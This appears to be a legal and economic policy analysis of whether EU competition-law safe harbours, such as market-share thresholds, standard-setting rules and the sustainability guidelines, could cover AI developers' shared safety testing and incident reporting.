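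It is debatable which of these measures is better. Sessions better reflect how much people rely on an assistant, but counting website and app visits may miss people's use of the assistants that Google and Meta build into their other products. In its December decision, AGCM (2025) found that Meta AI had more daily users on WhatsApp in Italy than ChatGPT did, although ChatGPT was far ahead elsewhere. AGCM gives only ranges because the exact numbers are confidential.

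Meta told investors in April 2025 that Meta AI had almost a billion monthly users across its apps. But in Sensor Tower's count, every company outside the top three has less than 5% of users, or fewer than about 120 million. If the count included all of Meta's billion, ChatGPT would have about 33% of users, Meta AI 30%, Gemini 20% and Claude 7%. These shares are rough because the two figures are more than a year apart and some people may appear in both. Still, even if nobody switched assistants, including Meta's figure would move Anthropic from just above 10% to comfortably below it.

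AGCM's own evidence on shares is weaker. In July 2025 it relied on a survey of 1,300 American adults, in which 31% had used Meta AI in the past 12 months and 31% had used ChatGPT. These percentages are not market shares, because one person can use several products and the total can exceed 100%. The survey also did not cover Europe.

None of the counts in the table measures revenue, and the two that give percentages are not specific to Europe. If most paying subscribers chose one assistant, its share by value could be far higher than its share of users. Total company revenue wouldn't help much, because it combines consumer subscriptions with sales to businesses, and European customers with everyone else. The Commission can demand sales figures from every supplier and reconstruct the market itself, a method it says works best when there are few suppliers. Developers checking whether they qualify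 for a safe harbour can't demand these figures, so they must rely on estimates.

Estimates of developers' market shares would go out of date quickly. Il Sole 24 Ore reports a forecast, cited by AGCM, that the EU market for generative AI would grow from 4.4 billion in 2024 to 11.7 billion in 2026. At that rate, a developer with 12% of the market in 2024 could double its sales by 2026 and its share would still fall to 9%. When a market is changing structurally, the Commission may measure shares over a period shorter or longer than a year, or even project them into the future, but it needs solid evidence of the expected changes.

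### How many rivals the thresholds require

The number of suppliers limits the possible market shares, so some of the missing figures matter less. If *n* companies have equal shares, any *k* of them together have *k*/*n* of the market. They are within a threshold *t* only if *k*/*n* ≤ *t*, so *n* must be at least *k*/*t*.

If all companies in a market have equal shares, two of them can stay within the 10% limit on combined share only if the market has at least 20 companies, including themselves (2 ÷ 0.10). Under the 25% limit, the market needs at least eight. For three companies, the minimums are 30 and 12. For six, the size of the Frontier Model Forum, they are 60 and 24.

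Real companies have unequal shares, which makes it harder for the largest to qualify. The largest *k* companies in a market of *n* always hold at least *k*/*n* of it, so in a market with seven suppliers, the two largest together hold more than 25%. Smaller companies may still qualify, because their shares are below the average.

If an authority measured frontier development by counting developers, the formula would give their actual shares. SpaceXAI, Mistral of France, the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and the Forum's six members make 12. Any two of them would hold 16.7%, over 10% but under 25%. Three would hold exactly 25% and still qualify for the research exemption, while all six Forum members together would hold 50%. But an authority might well decide that some of the 12 are too far behind to compete for the next frontier model. If it counted only four developers,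 any two would hold half the market.

### Actual pairs, and the Frontier Model Forum

The next table uses Sensor Tower's count of users. Because the count may have missed some rivals, the last column gives the share of the market, with those rivals included, that they would need to hold for the parties' combined share to fall to 25%. If the parties' combined share in the original count is *s*, the missing rivals would need a share of 1 − 0.25/*s*.

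| Parties | Combined share of users | Within 10%? | Within 25%? | Missing rivals needed for 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | 74.1% | No | No | 66% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 56.7% | No | No | 56% |
| Google and Anthropic | 38.0% | No | No | 34% |
| Anthropic and a company with 4% | 14.3% | No | Yes | None |
| Two companies with under 5% each | Under 10% | Yes | Yes | None |
| All six Forum members | At least 84.4% | No | No | At least 70% |

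OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in 2025, have a combined market share more than twice the higher limit. Including Meta's billion users in the market lowers that share to about 40%, which is still over the limit. OpenAI alone exceeds both limits on Graphite's figures.

Google and Anthropic are the closest of the three pairs to the 25% limit, and the only pair whose result depends on the measure. Their combined share is over the limit by users and probably under it by sessions. If Meta's users are counted, the pair's combined share by users is about 27%, close enough to the limit that an error in the data could change the result. Their lawyers could hardly advise them to rely on the exemption for research into assistants, because an authority could choose the less favourable figure.

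The thresholds leave smaller developers plenty of room to cooperate. The developers of every assistant outside the top three could join one research agreement with a combined share of only 15.6% of users. If Anthropic joined as well, the total would be 25.9%, just over the limit.

The Forum exceeds the 25% limit in the consumer market on either measure, since its members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It would also exceed the limit in a market for frontier development with fewer than 24 equal developers. In a market for selling model access to businesses, its six members could qualify only if outsiders made at least three quarters of all sales, which seems very unlikely even without exact figures. Evaluation services are the only one of these markets where the Forum has a realistic chance of staying within the limit, because three of its members sell evaluation tools mainly as an extra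 for cloud customers. The members would still have to be within the limit in every other market that their agreement affected.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Sales are therefore a poor measure of its importance. A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines pays the developer nothing. If a cloud company runs the model for the bank, the sale is the cloud company's, even if it had no part in training the model.

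The Commission accepts downloads as a measure in some markets, but a single download of a model might serve one hobbyist or a million customers. Counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, would be better, but the tokens that companies process privately are hard to count. Open-weight models can also restrain the prices of closed models, whatever share the open-weight models hold on paper. The Commission would consider this restraint when it assessed the effects of an agreement, but the restraint would not help developers meet a safe-harbour threshold, which depends on market share alone.

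Suppose that two developers together have 30% of paid model access in Europe. If private use of open-weight models made up a sixth of all use, and an authority counted it, their combined share would fall to 25%. For a pair with 60% of paid access to fall to the same share, open-weight models would need to account for more than half of all use.

Chinese developers' sales count towards market shares only if they are made to customers in the relevant geographic market. If that market is the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), their sales in China are excluded. If it is worldwide, all their sales count, which reduces the American companies' shares. American developers would therefore usually prefer a worldwide market, but the Commission will define one only if customers in Europe face much the same choice of suppliers and terms as customers elsewhere.

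Chinese models may also be imperfect substitutes for European customers. The Commission treats security and privacy as aspects of quality that can determine which products customers regard as interchangeable. A hospital that would not send patient records to a service in China might still run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. The hospital's market could then include the downloadable version of a model but not the online service.

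### Microsoft, Amazon and Google as investors

The largest developers have close ties to companies that also compete with them. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Amazon and Google are minority investors in Anthropic. These stakes probably add nothing to the investors' market shares, because companies' market shares are added together only where one has legal control of the other. The table above therefore treats all five companies as independent.

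Whether one developer controls another matters most for Microsoft. Sensor Tower puts Microsoft and Meta at less than 5% of users each, so they could make an agreement within the 10% limit. If Microsoft had the right to appoint most of OpenAI's board, its share would include ChatGPT's, and its combined share with Meta would exceed 46%.

If Google acquired Anthropic, Article 101 would no longer cover cooperation between them. But Google's users would count towards the combined share in Anthropic's agreements with other companies. For an agreement with a company that has 4% of users, the combined share would rise from 14.3% to 42%, and the agreement would not qualify for the research exemption if the parties signed it after the acquisition.

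## Whether a market-share threshold suits shared safety testing

The three leading developers hold too much of the consumer market for any two of them to rely on the EU thresholds there. A legislator who wanted to protect safety cooperation would therefore have to ask whether the European model is worth copying. The case for copying it has four premises:

1. Companies with a small combined market share have little power to harm competition.
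2. A published number cheaply assures those companies that their agreement is lawful.
3. Companies that are sure of the law will cooperate more on safety.
4. The companies below the number are the ones whose cooperation matters.

If all four were true, a threshold would improve safety while barely reducing competition. The first is largely true for testing, and the second and third are partly true. The fourth is mostly false, which weakens the argument most.

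### Small shares and small harm

Companies with 9% of a market can't do much damage by cutting their sales, because rivals soon replace what they withhold. This reasoning is weaker for innovation, because market shares measure past sales, while AI developers compete largely over what they will release next. For example, two start-ups with no revenue might run the only serious research programmes on detecting deception from a model's internal workings. Their combined share would be zero, yet an agreement to close one programme would end all competition in that research.

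The premise still holds for shared testing, because such agreements do not require developers to close research programmes. Developers that build a common test suite keep their own research teams unless they choose to merge them, and the Commission can withdraw the research exemption if they use it to eliminate a rival programme.

A large market share can also overstate a company's power. The think tank cep's *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment* found that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products, had become "notably more competitive than we anticipated". cep had feared that one company would take the whole market, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others now compete for it. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman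 Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. He saw greater risks in chips, power and construction.

If cep and Ferguson are right, a joint test by OpenAI and Google could do less harm than one would expect from their combined 74% share of chatbot users. But cep and Ferguson describe rivalry between companies that mostly make their decisions separately, which is weaker evidence of how those companies would behave after years of working together.

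### What a number settles

A threshold gives certainty only to companies that can calculate their market share. Frontier developers often can't, because authorities have not defined the market and the available measures give different results. Google and Anthropic are above 25% on one measure and probably below it on another, so their lawyers would still have to write the detailed legal opinion that the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

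Market shares also change quickly. The forecast that Italy's competition authority cited implies that the European market for generative AI grows by about 63% a year. If two developers start with 4% each and both triple their sales every year, their combined share grows by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.63, or about 1.84, each year. It starts at 8%, within the De Minimis Notice's 10% limit. After one year it reaches 14.7%, which exceeds the limit by more than the notice's tolerance allows, and after two years it reaches 27.1%, which is also above 25%.

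Growth causes fewer problems under the research exemption because the parties calculate their shares when they sign. A new rule for safety testing could use the same approach. A legislator could also remove much of the doubt about measurement by choosing one measure, such as revenue in the EU from subscriptions and model access, and having a public body publish each developer's share once a year. This measure would be crude and would miss most private use of open-weight models, but it would be more useful for a safe harbour than an accurate figure that only the Commission could compile, because anyone could look it up.

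This change would make the second premise true, with a modest drawback. Developers would know exactly whether they qualified, but the largest of them usually would not qualify.

### From certainty to cooperation

Contrary to the third premise, developers have reasons besides legal doubt to avoid shared testing, and a safe harbour would not change them. The main one is that they want to hide unreleased models from rivals. A European rule also would not protect them from an American class action over the same project. The 2025 cross-test went ahead without a safe harbour.

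Felstead gives the best answer to this objection. He accepts that authorities do not open an expensive investigation just because competitors work together, but he thinks companies under commercial pressure may still decide that the possible cost of a case outweighs the benefit of cooperating.

For example, suppose a shared test would save a developer €2 million, but its lawyers estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €3 billion fine. The expected fine is €3 million, so the developer declines. The test might be worth hundreds of millions to the public, but the developer receives only a small part of that benefit and bears all the legal risk. Safety work is unusually easy to deter in this way because so much of its value goes to people who are not customers.

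Certainty should therefore lead companies that qualify to cooperate somewhat more, but its effect on the others is less clear. A cautious lawyer may read a 25% limit as a warning to anyone above it, even though the law does not presume that exceeding it is unlawful. The American antitrust agencies foresaw this problem in their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They wrote that their safe harbours, called safety zones, were not meant to discourage collaborations outside them, but this might do little to reassure developers with 57% of a market.

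### Whose cooperation matters

The argument needs the fourth premise to link more cooperation to more safety. Small developers do matter, because a company with 1% of the market can train a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and if it publishes the parameters, it can't recall them. Market share is a poor guide to this danger. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of its sales.

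A market-share threshold lets a small developer cooperate, but mostly with other small developers. The companies with the largest safety teams would add their own market shares to the combined total. OpenAI has so many chatbot users that the research exemption would not cover its cooperation with any competitor in that market, however small.

The difficulty is greater for projects that work better as more developers join, such as sharing warnings about new attacks. In a market with 12 developers of equal size, each can warn 11 others, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 possible warnings from one developer to another. Three developers have exactly 25% of this market and can exchange six warnings, or 4.5% of the total. Six developers can exchange 30, or 23%. All 12 must take part for every warning to reach everyone who needs it.

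In a large market, a group with a combined share *s* can exchange roughly *s*² of the possible warnings, because both the sender and the recipient must belong to the group. Doubling the group's share makes the scheme about four times as useful. A 25% threshold ends the protection when the group can exchange about a sixteenth of the possible warnings.

The harm to competition also grows with the group's market share, *s*, which is why the thresholds exist. As a rough approximation, let the safety benefit be *Bs*² and the harm *Hs*², where *B* and *H* depend on what the members do together. The net benefit is then (*B* − *H*)*s*². Its sign depends only on *B* and *H*, and the market share affects only its size. If the members exchange attack methods, *B* is large and *H* is small, so the scheme should grow. If they exchange launch dates, *H* is larger than *B*, so the scheme is harmful at any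 size.

Real harm probably does not follow this curve over its whole range. It may rise sharply when the last strong outsider joins, because customers then have no alternative. Article 101(3) reflects this concern by requiring that the parties not be able to eliminate competition. Market share is therefore still useful evidence near the top of the range, but at 10% or 25% it is a much weaker guide to whether a testing agreement is worth having.

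Some shared testing does not depend on membership in this way. Three small developers could build a test suite under the research exemption and then license it to everyone, including OpenAI and Google. Each licence would need its own check under Article 101, but a plain licence to run a test rarely restricts competition. This is the best defence of the fourth premise, but it only works for tools that people can copy. Cross-testing is valuable because one leading developer examines another's model, and incident reports need the developers with the most users, who are likely to see the most attacks.

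A market-share threshold also applies whether or not an agreement concerns safety. Two developers with 8% of the market could use the research exemption to build a test for bioweapons risks or to make an assistant better at selling advertising. This has an advantage, because nobody has to decide what counts as safety and no company gains by labelling its agreement as safety work. But the threshold does not direct cooperation towards the dangers that prompted the request for an exemption.

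Felstead reached a similar judgement about the American guidelines. Their general safety zone covered collaborations that, together with their participants, held no more than 20% of each affected market. The agencies gave the example of a joint venture with 3% of a market, set up by two competitors with 6% each. The total of 15% was within the zone, but a third partner with 6% would have raised it to 21%, above the limit. Felstead thought this limit "would likely not prove helpful" to frontier developers, though he valued the zones as a precedent for agencies willing to be flexible.

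### The case for keeping the largest developers under scrutiny

Many competition lawyers would say that a threshold which excludes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is working as it should, because concentration is the reason for scrutiny. If companies that together serve most users coordinate, their customers have few alternatives, and even a small loss of rivalry affects many people. On this view, the developers' size, which they complain shuts them out of the safe harbour, is a good reason to examine their agreements.

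The structure of the industry strengthens this case. In *AI Antitrust* (December 2026), Anda Bologa described rising barriers to entry, such as the enormous sums needed for data centres and advanced chips, and high switching costs for customers. She quoted Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who argued that AI could in theory bring almost every classic antitrust problem into one ecosystem. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey warn that market power in AI "limits entry and variety" and could lower displaced workers' wages while raising the price of AI.

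Safety cooperation could itself add a barrier for competitors. If the largest developers wrote the tests that customers and governments came to expect, they could choose tests that suited their own products. For example, a test that required constant monitoring of users would be easy to meet for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but impossible for one that lets people download them. A group with 80% of the market might impose such a standard without intending to, while a group with 5% would be unable to impose it.

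Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, spoke about AI at Fordham's annual conference in New York on 17 September 2026. According to the European Commission's published text, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". She said that it could sometimes come too late in fast-moving digital markets, and that "we need ex-ante rules", which apply before any harm occurs. She also said that, since taking office, she had prioritised keeping the largest technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain power in AI.

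In these remarks Ribera was describing dominant companies that carry their power into a new market. She was not condemning a shared bioweapons test, but her remarks suggest she would be wary of a request to relax the rules for Google or Microsoft. In June she had already warned that economic, technological and informational power were "increasingly concentrated in the very same few hands", and that AI was speeding this up, as MLex (2026) reported.

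Other officials sounded more open. The day before Ribera's speech, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU lawmakers that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). On the day of the speech, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360.

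In April, Omeed Assefi, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations", Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reported.

Von der Leyen and Ribera may disagree less than it appears. In a Berlin speech in March, Ribera said that competition enforcement can complement political priorities, but that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". An exemption that gave up some competition to make the public safer would be such a trade-off, so by her reasoning the developers should ask legislators for it.

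Another opposing argument is that rivalry itself improves safety, a view Law360 attributes to Ribera. Business customers don't want a model that leaks their data or misleads their clients, so developers have a commercial reason to fix such faults before their rivals do and to advertise that they have. Developers also gain from exposing their rivals' failures. And because separate teams make different mistakes, they are less likely to all miss the same fault than developers who rely on one shared test suite.

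Suppose three developers' models have the same dangerous fault, and each developer's team has an independent 50% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team finds it is 87.5%. If the teams merge, assume the larger team has a 70% chance because it is more capable than any of the original teams but uses only one approach.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody finds the fault | Chance that any given model gets fixed |
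|---|---|---|
| Separate teams that keep their findings secret | 12.5% | 50% |
| One merged team | 30% | 70% |
| Separate teams that share their findings | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Rivalry makes it more likely that some developer finds the fault, but if that developer keeps it secret, the other two models remain exposed. The best arrangement is for developers to test separately and share what they find. The argument from rivalry is therefore a good reason to forbid them to merge their safety teams or promise not to exceed a common standard, but not to forbid them to share their findings.

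Felstead would add that competition does not reward every kind of safety. Customers notice when a model invents facts, but they may never learn that it could have helped someone else make a weapon. Developers who spend more on preventing such misuse fall behind those who don't, though each would prefer that they all spent more. Felstead cites a 2013 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which enmity between teams can increase the danger of a disaster.

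In the same model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners. A mathematical model isn't enough to decide policy, but this result is a safety reason, alongside the legal one, for keeping unreleased capability scores out of incident reports.

These arguments justify close scrutiny of agreements among the largest developers. However, a safe harbour that depends on market share in practice leads large developers to share less about dangerous faults than small ones do, and the arguments do not justify that result.

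### Raising the limit

The simplest fix is to raise the threshold. By Sensor Tower's figures, a 40% limit would cover Google and Anthropic but no pair that included OpenAI. A 60% limit would cover OpenAI and Anthropic. Covering OpenAI and Google would require a limit of about 75%, and covering the whole Frontier Model Forum would require at least 85%.

A threshold that high no longer identifies companies with little market power, so the first premise no longer supports it. It also faces a legal obstacle, because the Commission may exempt a category of agreements only if it can assume with sufficient certainty that they meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). The Commission could hardly assume in advance that companies with 85% of a market leave enough competition.

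It could make that assumption more safely about a narrow category, such as agreements to run a common test and keep all launch plans secret. But then the narrow definition would protect competition, and the 85% limit would add almost nothing. A moderate increase in the current threshold, to perhaps 40%, is easier to defend. It would help second-tier partnerships but would not resolve the central difficulty.

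### A threshold for smaller developers

A more modest plan would keep the threshold for small developers and handle the largest ones differently. A threshold suits small developers because they have the fewest lawyers and the least money for testing, and the harm they could do is limited. All the developers outside the top three could already build one evaluation centre together under the existing research exemption.

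The main gap for AI developers is in agreements that involve no research, such as running standard tests or exchanging incident reports. These agreements are covered only by the notice with a 10% limit or, in some cases, by the joint production exemption with a 20% limit. A legislator could extend the 25% limit for research agreements to them and have market share calculated at the date of signing, so that developers would not lose protection just because their products sold well.

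A rule that counted only the market shares of companies receiving information could make it easier for a large developer to help small ones. Suppose OpenAI, with 46% of the market, gives its test suite to three developers with a combined 9% and learns nothing about their models in return. The rule would count only the 9%. Including OpenAI's share would make little sense, because OpenAI gains no information it could use against the others. The rule would need a safeguard against one-way disclosures of prices or launch dates, since a rival can act on those without disclosing anything in return.

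This version is worth having, but it covers the companies whose agreements already carry the least legal risk. It would not reduce the legal risk of cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Measuring shares in evaluation services

If the law measured market shares in evaluation services, which most developers don't sell, nearly all of them could cooperate under any threshold. The research exemption may already allow measuring shares this way for a test suite, and a new rule could make that explicit.

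Measuring market share in evaluation services would miss the likely harm. If a joint test reveals that a rival's launch will be late, competition suffers in the market for AI models, even if the companies involved have no share of the market for evaluation services. Similarly, carmakers' share of the market for exhaust-testing equipment would not show whether they may lawfully agree on the size of their tanks.

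The existing evaluation market, in which independent firms sell testing to developers, also needs protection. If a few large developers pooled their tests and gave them away, they could take most of those firms' customers and go from no share of the market to nearly all of it. Customers would have cheaper tests but fewer testers independent of the companies they test.

Measuring market share in evaluation services alone could work for an agreement that is confined to building and maintaining tests, involves no exchange of results on unreleased models, and gives outside testers open access. These limits on what the parties do provide the protection, because they remove most of the risk in the model market.

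### Counting independent research efforts

The last way to fix the threshold is to count rivals instead of measuring market shares. The American guidelines of 2000 took this approach in a second safety zone, which covered research. The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration over its effects on innovation if at least three other independently controlled research efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to do closely substitutable research. The agencies would look at the size and timing of each effort, its access to money, skilled staff and intellectual property, and its ability to bring the results to market.

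The Commission proposed a similar test in its draft research regulation of March 2022 for companies that compete to create something new, where there are no sales from which to calculate a share. An agreement between such companies would have been exempt only if at least three comparable research efforts existed besides their own. Companies objected during the consultation that they seldom know what their rivals are researching in secret, so they could not tell whether they met the condition. The Commission dropped the test from the final regulation because it would have been hard to apply, and relied instead on its power to withdraw the exemption in individual cases.

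The two tests look alike, but the American count gave collaborations extra protection, and those that failed it faced only an ordinary assessment. The European count would have removed an exemption that such agreements already had, which helps to explain the resistance to it. A count designed to encourage safety testing should follow the American pattern.

If there are *n* comparable developers and three must stay outside the collaboration, up to *n* − 3 can work together. The table compares this rule with a 25% market-share limit for developers of equal size, and shows how many of the possible warnings each rule would let them exchange.

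| Comparable developers | Most that can join under a 25% limit | Warnings covered | Most that can join if three stay outside | Warnings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No agreement possible | 0% | No agreement possible | 0% |
| 5 | No agreement possible | 0% | 2 | 10% |
| 7 | No agreement possible | 0% | 4 | 29% |
| 8 | 2 | 4% | 5 | 36% |
| 12 | 3 | 5% | 9 | 55% |

Counting comparable outside developers is far more generous than a market-share limit in every market with more than four developers. The Forum's six members could all cooperate if three outside developers, such as SpaceXAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, counted as comparable. No market-share limit that the Commission would plausibly set would allow that. A count also makes more sense for research than a share does, because three capable outsiders can expose a group that has become complacent.

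Who could use the rule would then depend on how authorities interpreted "comparable". If an authority decided that only four companies were at the frontier, no two of them could use it. The secrecy that defeated the Commission's draft would be a smaller problem here, since frontier developers announce their models and outsiders test them within days, although their internal safety research is harder to see.

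The answer may also depend on the type of research. Universities, government institutes and independent testing firms can design good evaluations, so they could count as separate efforts when developers build a test suite together. Few of them could count when developers work together on a new method of training safer models, because that takes frontier-scale computing.

Felstead's doubts extend to this second American zone, and its scope partly supports them. The count protected a collaboration only from objections about innovation. An agency could still object to its effects on products already on sale, for which the 20% limit applied. OpenAI and Anthropic might have satisfied the count but exceeded the 20% limit. Neither zone bound private plaintiffs or protected a pause agreement that a court would condemn automatically.

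A modern version could apply the count to both kinds of effect, provided the parties exchanged no information about future products. It would still require three comparable developers to stay outside. Their absence matters little for a jointly built test suite, because they can license the finished product. It matters more for incident reports, because each outsider's frontier model may remain open to an attack the members have already learned to stop, unless the members can warn its developer without bringing it into the agreement.

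## EU exemptions that depend on how an agreement is built

Developers whose market shares exceed every threshold still have other ways to cooperate lawfully under EU law. These depend mostly on who can join an agreement, what it requires participants to do and what they tell one another. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which cover cooperation between competitors, set out two of them, one for technical standards and one for sustainability standards.

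### A safety test as an open standard

Competitors who agree on a standard generally do not restrict competition if they meet four conditions:

- all competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard;
- the procedure is transparent, so that outsiders can follow planned, current and finished work;
- nobody has to comply with the standard;
- everyone can obtain it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

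An agreement that misses one of these conditions is not presumed unlawful, but its members must assess it individually.

Standard-setting agreements have no market-share limit. The Commission accepts that a standard often works better when more of the industry helps to write it or uses it, so high shares don't necessarily point to harm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could therefore write a shared bioweapons test, even though they have 84% of chatbot users between them.

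The Frontier Model Forum would, however, have to let SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers help choose the tests, including in preparatory working groups. A small group may start alone to save time, as long as all competitors can get involved at the major milestones.

Admission rules can still be strict. Classification societies inspect ships and write technical safety rules for them. In 2009, their international association settled a Commission case by promising clearer membership criteria. The Commission wanted the criteria to admit any technically competent society without lowering the quality of the association's work. A testing body could also require its members to show that they can keep dangerous biological information secure, if the founders had to meet the same requirement.

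Secrecy is harder to reconcile with the fourth condition, effective access, because companies need the specification to apply a standard. Companies would probably have effective access if the method and the pass mark were published and a secure body, such as the evaluation centre, ran the dangerous prompts. The Commission has not ruled on such an arrangement.

The content of the test matters as well as the procedure. In one of the Commission's examples, an industry body writes a safety standard that a newcomer's product can't meet, although the product performs just as well. The Commission expects such a standard to restrict competition unless there is an objective reason for treating the product differently. A test that required constant monitoring of users would raise this problem for developers of open-weight models. The body that wrote the test would need to show that monitoring prevents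 a danger that other safeguards do not.

The third condition limits how much safety an open standard can deliver. Developers may publish a pass mark, but they no longer qualify for this route if they promise one another to release only models that meet it. In a 1977 case, manufacturers using Philips's video-cassette system had to make and sell only compatible equipment, and the Commission objected that this excluded other, perhaps better, systems. Putting pressure on outsiders is even riskier legally. If the developers asked cloud companies to refuse models that had not passed, the Commission would probably treat that as a restriction by object.

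An agreement that only one body may certify models would also need a separate justification. The Commission accepts exclusivity for a limited period, for instance to recover high start-up costs, if the fee is reasonable. Security concerns might justify exclusivity for a few hazardous tests, but are unlikely to justify it for a whole safety assessment.

### The soft safe harbour for sustainability standards

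Participants can bind themselves to a minimum if their agreement is a sustainability standard. The guidelines offer what the Commission calls a soft safe harbour for agreements that meet six conditions. The Commission considers these agreements unlikely to harm competition appreciably, though authorities can still intervene in individual cases. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) called the acceptance of binding minimum standards the "most eye-catching" part and a "step change". Colangelo (2024) found instead that the Commission had cautiously confirmed its traditional position while leaving some flexibility.

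| Condition | Equivalent for a shared safety standard |
|---|---|
| The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can help choose the standard | Developers outside the founding group can help write the tests |
| Outsiders have no direct or indirect duty to comply | Members do not ask suppliers to boycott untested models |
| The standard may bind participants, but they remain free to exceed it | Every member runs the agreed tests and may run stricter ones |
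| Participants exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires | Each member keeps its launch dates to itself |
| Everyone has effective and equal access to the result, including latecomers | A start-up can adopt the tests later and use any label that comes with them |
| Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants' combined share is at most 20% in every affected market | Large developers rely on the effect on price and quality |

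A low market share is only one way to meet the last condition. In the Commission's first example, breakfast-cereal producers with 100% of the market agree to reduce the empty space in their boxes. Packaging makes up 6% of the wholesale price and becomes about 10% cheaper, so the wholesale price falls by roughly half a per cent. The agreement qualifies even though it covers the whole market.

A testing standard might pass in the same way. Suppose it costs each developer €4 million a year and each has European sales of €800 million. If developers passed the whole cost on to customers, prices would rise by 0.5%. For comparison, the Commission sees no appreciable harm in a fair-wage label that covers 85% of clothing sales and whose estimated effect on prices ranges from a 0.5% fall to a 0.8% rise.

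Quality is a more difficult issue than price, because although testing a model does not make it worse, a standard that also required safeguards could lead models to refuse harmless chemistry questions. If many customers noticed, large developers could fail the last condition. Linklaters' *Baby steps* points out that broad industry schemes bring larger benefits but will probably exceed the 20% share. Schemes that exceed it and also raise prices or reduce quality need an individual assessment.

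The soft safe harbour does not cover agreements that limit participants' output, so a fixed six-month pause would fall outside it. A promise to release a model only after it meets a minimum safety score is less clearly excluded. It resembles the clothing companies' promise not to sell clothes made below the agreed wage standard, which the Commission accepted. But a clothing company can switch suppliers, while a developer might spend months repairing a model, during which the promise would work much like a pause.

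Recommended limits carry less risk than binding ones. The Commission also considers a case in which food manufacturers with 70% of sales agree on recommended fat levels, after research by a government-funded think tank. It expects these to become maximum levels in practice, but thinks the agreement is unlikely to restrict competition because the manufacturers still compete on price, taste and other qualities. Unlike the carmakers, who limited how clean their exhausts would be, the food manufacturers limit something harmful. Developers could argue that a recommended limit on how much help a model gives with bioweapons is more like the fat levels than the exhaust agreement. The argument would be weaker for a limit on general capability, because capability is much of what customers pay for.

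### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The guidelines define sustainable development broadly, as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It includes economic, environmental and social development. Their list of objectives includes human rights, animal welfare and "resilient infrastructure and innovation", and the Commission says the list is not exhaustive.

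Preventing AI-assisted attacks on power grids fits "resilient infrastructure" quite well, and preventing an engineered pandemic fits the concern for future generations. The Commission's economic reasoning about negative externalities fits even better. These are costs that producers and consumers impose on others and do not fully take into account. A developer that saves money on testing its models for bioweapons risks imposes such a cost, since most of the potential victims are not its customers.

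The objection to the developers' reading is that the Commission wrote the chapter as part of its environmental programme, the European Green Deal, and neither the chapter's list nor its examples mention product safety or security. If every safety benefit counted, almost any industry could call its common rules a sustainability standard. A court could accept the developers' reading, but their lawyers could not promise that it would. The cautious option is to design the agreement to also meet the four conditions for ordinary standards, which means giving up the binding minimum.

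Under the sustainability chapter, an agreement also falls outside Article 101 if its only aim is to ensure compliance with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty that a state has not fully implemented or enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention binds most countries, but it contains no precise requirement about what an AI model may answer, so a common testing standard would go well beyond it and would not qualify.

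### Whether avoided accidents benefit consumers

Agreements that fit neither kind of standard can still satisfy Article 101(3) if customers in the affected market benefit enough. The Commission recognises three kinds of benefit.

Customers may benefit directly from using a safer product, such as an AI agent that no longer deletes a company's files or leaks its data. They may also value the protection of others enough to pay for it, as some people pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood. Surveys can measure this willingness to pay, but people often overstate what they would pay, and the Commission warns companies not to attribute their own preferences to consumers.

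The third kind, collective benefits, matters most for catastrophic risks. These benefits reach a wider group whether or not its members value them as customers. The Commission counts the part that goes to customers in the affected market, if those customers substantially overlap with the wider group. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit can count. People who buy clothes made from sustainably grown cotton mostly live far from the fields, so the environmental benefit to cotton-growing areas does not count in this way.

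Chatbot users are more like the drivers, because a pandemic would reach them along with everyone else. Suppose that 100 million of Europe's 450 million people use the affected models, and that a joint safety measure costs each user €2 in delay and higher prices. If the measure makes an accident that would cost every European €1,000 less likely, users are compensated when the chance falls by at least 0.2 percentage points, since 0.2% of €1,000 is €2. If the law counted the benefit to all 450 million people, a fall of about 0.044 points would be enough. Leaving out non-users therefore makes the required reduction 4.5 times as large, and counting victims outside Europe would widen the gap.

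Avoided accidents can therefore count, but developers would struggle to prove how many a shared test had prevented. The Commission wants benefits to be objective, concrete and verifiable, and nobody can show that a shared test made a pandemic 0.2 percentage points less likely. If figures are unavailable, it accepts other evidence of a clear and more than marginal effect on consumers. It gives particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations, so a government institute's finding that a joint test had exposed a serious flaw would help more than the developers' own estimates.

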